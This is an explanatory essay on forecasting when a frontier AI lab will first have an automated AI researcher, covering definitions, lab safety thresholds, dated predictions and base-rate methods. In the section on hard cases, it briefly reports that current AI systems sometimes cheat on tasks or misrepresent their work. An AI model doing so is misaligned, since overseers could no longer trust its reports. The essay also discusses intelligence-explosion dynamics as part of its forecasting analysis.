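# Forecasting when an AI lab will have an automated AI researcher, and how the mid-2025 date fared

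## What would count as an AI researcher inside a lab

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do the work of a human AI researcher at a frontier lab, from choosing questions to interpreting results, with little human help. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Forecasters try to estimate when one of these labs will first have such a system for its own use. Some people thought this could happen by the middle of 2025, but it did not. Because the outcome is known, that date is convenient for studying how such forecasts work and where they go wrong.

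A forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster means by "AI researcher." People have used the term for anything from a capable assistant to a replacement for a lab's entire research staff, and the two may arrive years apart.

### The work, and why a lab would automate it

Most research at a frontier lab is experimental. A researcher picks a question, such as whether a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics, and designs an experiment to answer it, usually on a small model because full-size ones cost too much to train for every test. The researcher then writes or adapts the code, starts the training run on a cluster of chips and deals with whatever breaks. Afterwards, someone has to decide whether the gain is real or noise, whether it would hold up in a larger model, and what to try next. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes much of this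 as slow, repetitive work in which researchers adjust hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run), run thousands of tests and compare the outputs.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is scarcer. It matters because computing power, or "compute", is limited even at the richest labs, and a bad experiment takes up chips that a good one could have used. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, told Transformer that the top human researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the "double digits".

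A lab can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. It releases the model later, after safety testing and product work, and sometimes much later if it is short of chips to serve customers or would rather not show rivals what it has. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate three dates that forecasts often run together: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it enters widely used products; and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. American factories, for example, adopted electricity two to four decades before it made them more productive. A forecast about a lab's internal AI researcher concerns only the first date, when the capability exists and the lab starts using it, and outsiders may learn of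 that date months afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the independent evaluator METR found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving faster with AI help, and Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up.

Automating this work matters to forecasters because AI research produces better AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it further. They estimate that once systems reach expert level at today's running costs, one developer's existing compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*,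 which compares the growth in research labour with the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate if it equals 1, and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates they cite for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but these are very uncertain, and a shortage of compute for experiments or the length of training runs could still limit the pace. Even so, anyone forecasting AI's effects on jobs or security in the 2030s needs some view of when this loop might start.

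### A forecast is a spread over dates

Forecasters spread probability over dates, and leave some for "never". Here is an invented example, from someone writing at the start of 2024:

| Period in which the system first exists | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2025 | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of 2025 | 5% | 15% |
| 2026 | 10% | 25% |
| 2027 | 14% | 39% |
| 2028 | 18% | 57% |
| 2029 | 12% | 69% |
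| 2030 | 8% | 77% |
| Later, or never | 23% | 100% |

The most likely single year is 2028, and the median, the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls around August of that year. The 10% in the top row is the early tail. The forecaster can therefore truthfully say both "10% by mid-2025" and "most likely 2028", and a journalist who quotes only one will make the forecaster sound either alarmed or relaxed.

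Suppose mid-2025 then passes without the system. The forecaster strikes out the top row and divides the others by 0.9 so that they again add up to 100%. The chance for 2028 rises from 18% to 20%, and the median slips from August to November 2028. Three months is a small correction, and rightly so, since this person had always thought a miss nine times as likely as a hit. Somebody who had put 80% on mid-2025 gave the miss only a 20% chance and has much more explaining to do. (In practice both would also revise on whatever else they had learned by then, which could easily matter more.)

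### From research intern to AGI

The least demanding target is a research intern, a system that does research tasks that a human assigns and checks, such as reproducing a published result or testing a list of settings. OpenAI has used the name for an interim goal on the way to an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

The next two milestones concern programming alone. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the lab's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model from Kokotajlo's group, uses an automated coder instead. A lab has one when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

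It isn't clear whether the superhuman coder or the automated coder is harder to reach. A superhuman coder has to match the best engineer on every task, so failing on one class of bug would disqualify it. The automated coder milestone depends on whether a lab would rather lose its human engineers or its AI coders. A lab might well give up a few hundred excellent engineers to keep an enormous number of fast, fairly good AI coders, even if losing the engineers hurt it badly. But a lab with no human engineers would have nobody to help when the AI gets stuck, which is a strong reason to keep a few. Neither milestone includes deciding what the code is for, so a lab could reach both and still depend on people for every research idea.

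A full automated researcher chooses the questions as well as answering them, so it needs research taste in addition to coding skill. It also has to notice when a result is too good to be true.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is broader still. Sarma and colleagues mostly follow OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. They also list several other definitions, including a stricter one that requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. (Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" for a similar idea.) Forecast dates depend heavily on the wording, even when two descriptions sound nearly the same to most people. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they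 would have automated all labour by 2116, 69 years later.

AGI forecasts are therefore a poor substitute for forecasts of an automated AI researcher. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the one business AI companies know firsthand. A forecaster could give a median of 2029 for an automated researcher and 2040 for AGI without contradiction.

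### What the labs' own safety frameworks count

Frontier labs have written their own definitions into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as models reach dangerous levels of ability. These definitions have the advantage that someone at the lab must apply them.

Anthropic's October 2024 framework set a threshold that a model could cross in either of two ways. It could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely, or it could greatly speed up effective scaling, which is roughly the combined growth of training compute and of the efficiency with which labs use it. In March 2025 the company split this into two thresholds, which were still in force in mid-2025. The entry-level threshold became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but Anthropic (2026) conceded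 in its log of policy updates that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The entry-level researcher does not appear in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. A lab-wide threshold stands in its place, and Anthropic can reach it by either of two routes:

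- **Substitution.** Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, and it is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more chips would not count, and the trend must look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

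"Double" here means two years' worth of progress in one. If normal progress multiplies effective scale by 9 in a year (3 times the compute and 3 times the efficiency), doubled progress multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic compares the new rate both with what it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. In April 2026 it clarified that it meant doubled progress, not doubled researcher productivity, which may not double progress. In July it added that flat or slowing overall AI progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools, because such a trend gives little reason to expect a runaway.

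On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, described that model as not close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. Both statements can hold because Anthropic met the threshold through accelerated research, so a lab can cross its own AI-research threshold without having an automated researcher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the July models met the threshold. In an earlier review, published that May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's safety argument for overlooking a large acceleration that comes before full automation.

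OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, whose April 2025 version sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as proof either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This version replaced a December 2023 draft that covered such abilities under the broader heading of model autonomy.

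A lab whose progress had doubled because of AI would meet Anthropic's top threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI's "High" level describes an assistant, which is closer to the research intern than to a system that could run a project.

### Three hard cases

Definitions of an automated AI researcher are less clear when applied to particular systems, such as an AI that writes 90% of a lab's code, one that finishes multi-day tasks specified by humans, or one that runs whole research projects but picks poor questions.

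| Target | Writes 90% of the code | Finishes multi-day tasks humans specify | Runs whole projects, picks poor questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman coder | No | Only if it matches the best engineer at everything | Unclear |
| Automated coder | Perhaps | Probably | Probably |
| OpenAI "High" (2025) | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher (2025) | No | Nearly | Probably |
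| Anthropic's doubled progress (2026) | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Full automated researcher | No | No | No |
| AGI | No | No | No |

The 90% figure is close to what one lab has seen. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic had passed 80% by May 2026. But that share measures only the volume of code. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's week and AI does 90% of it instantly. The week's work then takes 55% as long, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. Even at 100%, the researcher would be only twice as fast, because the thinking and waiting that fill the other half of the week would take as long as before. The remaining tenth of the code may also be the hard part, which would rule out a superhuman coder. Whether the AI counts as an automated coder is a closer call, since a lab in this position might prefer losing its engineers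 to losing the AI.

A system that can do multi-day tasks still needs a human to specify them. Turning a vague worry ("the model gets worse at long documents, why?") into a job with a clear finish is a large part of research. Someone also has to check the result, since today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note. The system still comes near Anthropic's old entry-level threshold, because junior researchers also get their tasks from someone else. But unlike junior researchers, it doesn't tend to come back partway through to say that the task makes no sense.

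People argue mainly about the third system, and whether its bad taste in experiments disqualifies it. Prototypes exist, including an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. If one in five experiments chosen by good researchers is useful, but only one in fifty chosen by the AI, each useful result takes ten times as much compute. A lab with spare chips could tolerate that, but real labs are always short of chips and would soon have people choosing the questions again, which turns this case into the previous one. On the other hand, a tireless system could make up for bad taste by trying many more ideas, provided that small experiments predict what will work at full scale. Whether they do is unsettled, and Chan and colleagues list it among the main unknowns about how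 far automated research could go. A forecaster who expects small experiments to be informative should expect the full researcher sooner.

Progress could double at a lab with any of the three systems, because doubling depends on the lab's speed and hardly at all on who chooses the experiments. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though that share is uncertain. Yet AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

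### Resolution criteria

Forecasters call the written conditions that decide whether an event has happened its resolution criteria. For the arrival of an automated AI researcher, a workable set is the following. On the date in question:

1. At least one frontier lab is using the system in its own work. It may be a single model or many models working together. Public release is unnecessary, and a demonstration that nobody at the lab relies on is not enough.
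2. The system does most of the lab's AI research work: more than half, counted in the hours skilled people would need, of the kinds of work that human research staff at such a lab did in 2024.
3. That work includes choosing experiments. Humans may set broad goals, budgets and safety limits. Within those, the system decides what to try next, and the lab normally lets its choices stand.
4. Humans do not direct it step by step. They may review results as a research manager reviews a team's, but they do not write out its tasks or repair most of what it produces.
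5. The arrangement has lasted at least a month, at a cost the lab is willing to keep paying.

The second condition specifies a fixed year so that a system can't meet it merely by adding to the lab's research. Without the fixed year, a system that ran a hundred thousand trivial experiments would soon be doing "most" of that research. The second condition also makes the target easier to reach than Anthropic's substitution route, which requires AI to replace every researcher. The third makes it harder to reach than the standard for an entry-level researcher, whom nobody expects to set a direction. None of the three hard cases qualifies. The system with poor taste comes closest, and would qualify at a lab that let it choose anyway and was satisfied with the results.

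The relevant date is when internal use meets the conditions, even if proof comes out later, so a fair judge would wait about a year for lab documents, outside evaluations and staff accounts. The deadline for the mid-2025 case is 31 July 2025. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's own figures, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% that August, which gives a rough idea of how demanding "most" is.

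## Who expected such a system by mid-2025, and how likely they thought it

No well-known forecast from 2023 or 2024 made mid-2025 the most likely date for an automated AI researcher. Most people who named 2025 meant something else, such as a chatbot that could pass for an educated person, or "AGI" without specifying a test for it. Forecasters who thought carefully about automated research spread their probability over many years, with mid-2025 near the early end.

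The forecasts that most closely described an automated researcher gave dates later than mid-2025. In 2024 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an interviewer that his median estimate for when AI would replace his job was "maybe five years." Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in June 2024 that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

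### What people said about 2025

In August 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might come across as "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation. The early end of that range is August 2025, almost exactly the deadline of the worked case. Amodei gave no probability, and added that safety thresholds might delay it. His target was also far short of an automated researcher, since the chatbots of mid-2025 arguably met it but none could run a research programme.

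Elon Musk made a much bolder claim in 2024, that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of the following year. Taken literally, this includes AI researchers, so it is the one prominent forecast that implied an automated researcher was more likely than not by the end of 2025. But Musk didn't define "smarter" or say how to test it. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection of dated forecasts, rated the claim mostly false and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge.

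The programmer Victor Taelin made a testable prediction. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. Taylor marks this prediction simply false. Even if Taelin had won, the result would have been little evidence about AI research, where no software can check whether an experiment was worth running.

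Forecasting sites used a more modest target, "weakly general AI". To qualify on Metaculus, which pools its users' forecasts, a single system had to pass several tests, including a form of the Turing test, SAT mathematics questions and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. At one point the community's date was 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market that Victor Li ran on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Metaculus reports a median, so its users then thought weak AGI about as likely as not by that date. In November 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark marvelled that the wait on Metaculus had fallen from 20 years to three, which would put the date in late 2026, so users had either moved away from the October 2025 date by then or not yet reached it. Taelin, Musk and Tegmark all appear in Taylor's collections, Tegmark in *2023 in AI predictions*.

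Traders on Li's own market at one stage gave weak AGI a 29% chance of arriving by the end of 2025. That figure is partly a forecast of whether experts would recognise weak AGI, because Li had dropped the Metaculus tests and would decide by his own judgement, provided most industry experts agreed with him. He wrote that he basically expected weak AGI to arrive but was betting against it because he doubted the experts would recognise it. Even under the Metaculus tests, a system could qualify without being able to design an experiment.

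Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, was the most specific. Ngo, then at OpenAI, ranked AI systems by how long a human expert would need to match them. A "one-minute AGI", for example, beats most experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have a minute for each. He thought the systems of May 2023 were already past one second, close to one minute, and a couple of years from one hour. He then listed things that he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025:

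- review papers better than most peer reviewers
- design, code and distribute whole apps, though not the most complex ones
- beat any human at any computer task that takes a typical office worker ten minutes
- write publishable books of 50,000 words

His own guess for most of the list was about two years, which would have been spring 2025. He allowed an extra nine months because other people might judge the results more strictly.

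Ngo does not seem to have expected an automated researcher by mid-2025, because he also listed things the best humans would still do better at the end of that year. Two of them were pursuing a plan robustly over several days and generating scientific breakthroughs. An automated researcher needs the first ability and, at a frontier lab, a fair amount of the second. When Kokotajlo asked him how long multi-day coherence would take, Ngo answered six to seven years. He reasoned that a day has roughly 10,000 seconds of work, that AI was at about one second, and that this figure might grow tenfold every year and a half, which would mean four tenfold steps over six years.

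In May 2023, Kokotajlo expected growth to speed up as AI began to help with AI research. His central guesses were 100 seconds for 2025 and 2,000 seconds for 2026, and he expected AI to be automating large parts of AI research by the time it reached 2,000 seconds. His guess for 2025 was a twentieth of that level. Ngo's guess for 2025 was lower, at 25 seconds.

### Four years, thirteen or forty

Six months later, in November 2023, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, debated the question in writing for three hours with two people who disagreed with him: Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, and Ege Erdil of Epoch, a research group that studies AI trends. Oliver Habryka, who published the exchange as *AI Timelines*, asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

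Kokotajlo and Cotra both estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI, allowed for better algorithms, and asked when a lab would have that much. Kokotajlo's compute estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower, mainly because he thought the AI could learn most of what it needed from short tasks, which take little compute to train on. For example, he suggested 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus 100 million or fewer examples of tasks lasting a million seconds (about twelve days). Cotra had once expected the AI to need far more training on long tasks, but by 2023 she largely agreed with him.

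She still had several reasons to expect a later date. Models were poor at picking up new skills from a few examples, and they behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Useful products had also taken longer than she expected, and those of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. She didn't think any of these problems ruled out such a system, but each meant a bigger model or more tinkering. She also pointed out that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, almost any doubt is a reason to say longer.

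They came closest to discussing an automated researcher when Kokotajlo brought up GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. He said it was already good at coding, and he could not believe it would take another ten years and 10,000 times the training compute to get from there to an AI engineer working for OpenAI at ten times human speed. Cotra replied that a 10,000-fold increase was less than two GPT generations, which seemed roughly right to her. Kokotajlo, who worked on one of OpenAI's capabilities teams, guessed that such an engineer would make its research about ten times as fast. Habryka wondered how, since faster engineers do not make chips arrive sooner. Cotra expected the tenfold gain eventually, but only after labs had spent some time fitting the first such systems into their work. She agreed with Kokotajlo that labs would be using AI engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy.

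The year 2025 came up when Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil thought the right correction was to multiply a forecast, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. Kokotajlo thought the law applied to people who imagine a series of steps and forget the snags, not to people who extend a trend line. He could "quite easily" see it happening in 2025, but since things take longer than he expects, he doubled the wait and got a median of 2027. So 2025 was his date if nothing went wrong, and he expected it to take longer.

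Erdil's 40-year median came from a different doubt, about whether compute-based models captured most of what mattered. He gave even odds that they did, in which case he would more or less agree with Cotra. If they didn't, he saw no other clear route to AGI, and the wait could be very long. He put a third of his probability on more than 75 years and a fifth on more than 175. His median was therefore three times as far away as Cotra's, even though he took her model quite seriously. Erdil expected the AI systems of 2030 to lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail at debugging complex code and have weak intuitions about which research directions were promising. Cotra shared some of his doubts about AI transferring its skills to unfamiliar tasks, but thought labs could get around the problem by training directly on AI research, which would make the systems good at coding as a specialized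 skill.

Kokotajlo also sketched a dated scenario and asked each of them how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 if the scenario's stages came true one after another.

| If events had reached this stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (November 2023) | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Third quarter of 2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
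| Early 2025: a bigger model, decent at some new games on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Third quarter of 2025: lab researchers about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all of a lab's machine-learning research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Third quarter of 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil raised his probability from 30% to 95% because he took the early-2026 stage to mean an AI that could do almost everything involved in running a lab. He said he might barely change his estimate if the AI could automate only the research. Cotra and Kokotajlo expected automated research itself to bring AGI soon afterwards, so they had already done most of their updating by then.

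In this scenario, the labs have very good assistants on 31 July 2025 but no automated researcher until early 2026. Kokotajlo later stressed that he had written it as a thought experiment and that his median forecast was about a year later than the scenario's timeline.

Afterwards, Kokotajlo and Erdil worked out a possible bet over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't code, had ideas for machine-learning experiments that he could only run with engineers' help. The bet would be on whether AI assistants could replace those engineers, writing and debugging the code while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. Kokotajlo thought they probably could within four years, and Erdil thought they probably couldn't within 15. If it happened within four years, by around the end of 2027, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view. Otherwise, Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's.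 Even if Kokotajlo won, a human would still be choosing the experiments, so the system would not meet the criteria for an automated researcher.

Early in 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went back over the exchange. He found Kokotajlo somewhat too aggressive about 2024 and Erdil much too slow. Erdil's median world had AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and it took 20 months. It also had single AI labs earning around $30 billion a year after ten years, whereas Greenblatt's extrapolation of OpenAI's revenue got there in three. Cotra wrote that AI agents were improving at software tasks almost twice as fast as she had expected, and shortened her timelines. (She was still waiting for one that could reliably book her a flight.)

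### What the wider field thought

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had each spent hundreds of hours on the question, unlike most AI researchers, whose answers look quite different. In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, and released the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median forecasts were 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for automating all labour. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027.

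Other respondents were asked about whole occupations, and their combined forecast reached 10% only in 2037. The medians for tasks and occupations are nearly twice as far apart as Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, though they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Perhaps people think of exam questions when asked about tasks, and of a nurse or a plumber when asked about jobs. Whatever the cause, the respondents can't have had a settled date in mind that didn't depend on how the question was framed.

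If the 10% chance by 2027 is spread evenly from October 2023, it implies about a 4% chance before August 2025. The same calculation for the occupations question gives about 1%. Both targets are far broader than an automated AI researcher, so a respondent who gave them a 4% chance could reasonably have given the researcher a higher one. We can't tell how much higher from Grace and colleagues' two headline questions.

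### How much probability fell on mid-2025

Kokotajlo gave the clearest numbers in early 2024, while he was still at OpenAI. In an online thread about pension savings, he said he expected to need his money within three years because he put a 50% chance on AGI by then. He assigned 15% to 2024 and 15% to 2025. When someone asked whether he really believed there was a 15% chance of AGI in 2024, he said he did.

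Spreading the probability Kokotajlo assigned to 2025 evenly over the year gives a little under 24% by the end of July. He meant AGI, and he expected automated AI research slightly before it, so his probability for an automated researcher by mid-2025 must have been at least that high. This is well above anything Cotra or Erdil would have accepted. It also means that Kokotajlo, an OpenAI insider and one of the most bullish forecasters in the field, thought the system would probably not exist by mid-2025.

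| Forecaster | Target | By | Probability | Compared with an automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Seems well educated for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | "Could happen" | Much easier |
| Ngo, 2023 | Ten-minute computer tasks, whole apps and more | End of 2025 | Over 50% each | Easier; expected humans to lead in research |
| Metaculus, at one point | Weakly general AI | October 2025 | 50% | Easier; no research involved |
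| Manifold, at one point | "Weak AGI", if experts agree | End of 2025 | 29% | Easier, and vague |
| Taelin, 2024 | Proves theorems as well as Taelin | End of 2025 | Offered a large bet | One skill |
| Musk, 2024 | Smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Probably" | Harder, with no test |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | AGI | End of 2025 | 30% | Harder |
| Cotra, 2023 | Can do 99% of remote jobs | 2026 or 2027 | About 25% | Harder |
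| AI authors, 2023 | Better at every task | 2027 | 10% | Much harder |

The last column affects how each probability applies to an automated AI researcher. A system that could do 99% of remote jobs could almost certainly do AI research, so the probability of such a system by a given date is a minimum for the probability of an automated researcher by then. A forecast for a target easier than an automated researcher sets no such minimum. Metaculus users could have been certain of weakly general AI by October 2025 and still thought an automated researcher was decades away. Nearly all the high percentages in the table are for these easier targets, and a reader who saw only the headlines about "AGI in 2025" would have come away with a far higher probability than the forecasters' own definitions support.

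Many people thought the discussion premature. In Taylor's 2023 collection, Ted Sanders puts transformative AGI by 2043 at under 1%, and the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to take centuries to surpass humans at almost all tasks. Their forecasts imply a probability of almost zero for such a system by mid-2025.

### The same people since then

Anthropic became more definite as 2025 went on. In March it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In September its co-founder Jack Clark said things were still "pretty well on track".

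Greenblatt tried to make this forecast checkable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025. He took Amodei's descriptions of powerful AI and worked out what such a system would have to be able to do:

- advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or lab, in most fields
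- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would count Anthropic's forecast as false if AI obviously can't do these things at the start of July 2027. He expected the first of them to be the easiest to settle, at least for people who work at the labs. The first is also close to the definition of an automated AI researcher, which makes Anthropic's forecast one of the few official ones for such a system. Anthropic never gave a probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%. His own estimate was 6%.

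Greenblatt did not want to wait until July 2027, so he worked backwards to estimate what Anthropic should expect before then. He compressed the timeline of *AI 2027* to 60% of its length. On this schedule, AI would usually succeed at two-week engineering tasks by June 2026 and at tasks of many months by September. It would fully automate research engineering in December 2026 and all AI research in February 2027. Greenblatt thought this was far too fast. The trend in METR's tests pointed to a time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time) of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he thought breakthroughs big enough to break such a trend came perhaps once in ten years. He had most sympathy for the objection that AI had gone from hopeless to fairly decent at independent software work in a year and a half, so another year and a half might be enough for full automation.

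Progress has since been faster than Greenblatt's trend line. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. Greenblatt suggested halving such figures to estimate performance on a lab's real engineering work, which gives 13 or 14 hours. That is more than the single working day he expected by early 2027, but a small fraction of the two weeks that Anthropic's schedule required by June. Anthropic also said in November 2026 that its new model was not close to replacing all its researchers, which makes February look very early. The forecast has not failed yet, but it would need extraordinary progress over the winter.

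Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was three to five years away. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reported that he now expected it in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". His co-founder Shane Legg had long given AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and, according to Taylor, joked in 2025 that this now meant 50% within three years. In November 2026 he gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg is unusual in having kept nearly the same date as it approached.

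Musk and Taelin postponed their predicted dates by a year. In Taylor's collection, Musk says in 2025 that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure", and Taelin calls AGI in 2026 more likely than not. Kokotajlo also moved to a later forecast. In 2025 he expected strong AGI in five to ten years, while Erdil saw about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years.

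### Inside knowledge and incentives

Many of the people who took 2025 seriously worked at AI companies, and there are opposite ways to read that.

One advantage lab employees have as forecasters is that they see models months before anyone else does. This matters more here than in most AI forecasts because an automated researcher would first appear inside a lab. Kokotajlo knew how his team spent its time when he estimated how much an AI engineer would speed it up, while Erdil could only guess. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and his median year for AGI was still 2027 in early 2025, when he no longer had an employer to please. Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's date is very unlikely but gives the company some credit for publishing one.

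However, a company raising billions of dollars benefits when investors and recruits think AGI is near. One trader on the Manifold market compared asking industry experts about AGI to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Critics also point out that Amodei predicted "two to three years" in August 2023 and again in 2025, so the date seems to keep moving back. This is somewhat unfair, since the first prediction was about holding an educated conversation for an hour and the second was about outperforming almost all humans at almost all tasks. But listeners who heard only the number of years would have had good reason to discount it the second time.

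Sceptics have incentives too, though weaker ones. An academic who says "decades" sounds sober, and nobody will be able to check the forecast until then. Taylor notes a related problem with collections like hers. Striking predictions about next year tend to come from people who expect a lot from it, so a list of failed forecasts for 2025 will make the whole field look more excitable than it was.

Inside knowledge probably deserved some weight in 2023, but only for forecasts a few months ahead. People at a lab knew roughly what its next model could do but much less about the one after that, and mid-2025 was further off still. OpenAI's staff also disagreed, so an outsider who wanted to defer to them would have had to choose whom to believe. Kokotajlo could easily imagine AGI in 2025, Schulman thought his job would last about five more years, and Ngo, who said his predictions used no OpenAI-specific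 information, expected humans to still be ahead in scientific breakthroughs at the end of 2025.

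## Setting a base rate

Forecasters usually get a base rate by counting. To estimate the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year, you find out what fraction of other new restaurants did. But nobody had built an automated AI researcher by the start of 2024, so counting gives zero successes in 68 years of AI research, and a probability of zero. That can't be right, since the same method would rule out every invention until the day it appeared. Also, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero.

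### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, which is far too confident if the person has seen only three sunrises.

Laplace made two assumptions. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and before the first trial every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For AI, a trial could be a year of research, and a success the arrival of the system. After *n* failures in a row, the calculation goes like this:

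1. If the true chance is *p*, the probability of *n* straight failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each value of *p* keeps that fraction of its original weight. After ten failures, *p* = 0.01 keeps 90% of its weight and *p* = 0.5 keeps about a thousandth.
2. The remaining weight adds up to the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). Dividing by this total turns the weights back into probabilities.
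3. The chance of success on the next trial is the average of *p* under these new probabilities, or (*n* + 1) times the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. That integral equals 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)), so the answer is 1/(*n* + 2).

Davis (2021), in *Derivation of Laplacian Smoothing*, works through the same argument with a coin of unknown weighting. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* also has a simpler proof without calculus, based on a billiard-ball problem posed by Thomas Bayes. The first ball rolled along a table marks a point, and each later ball counts as a success if it stops to the left of that marker. After *n* failures, the marker is the leftmost of *n* + 1 balls. The next ball succeeds only if it is the leftmost of all *n* + 2, and each ball is equally likely to be leftmost.

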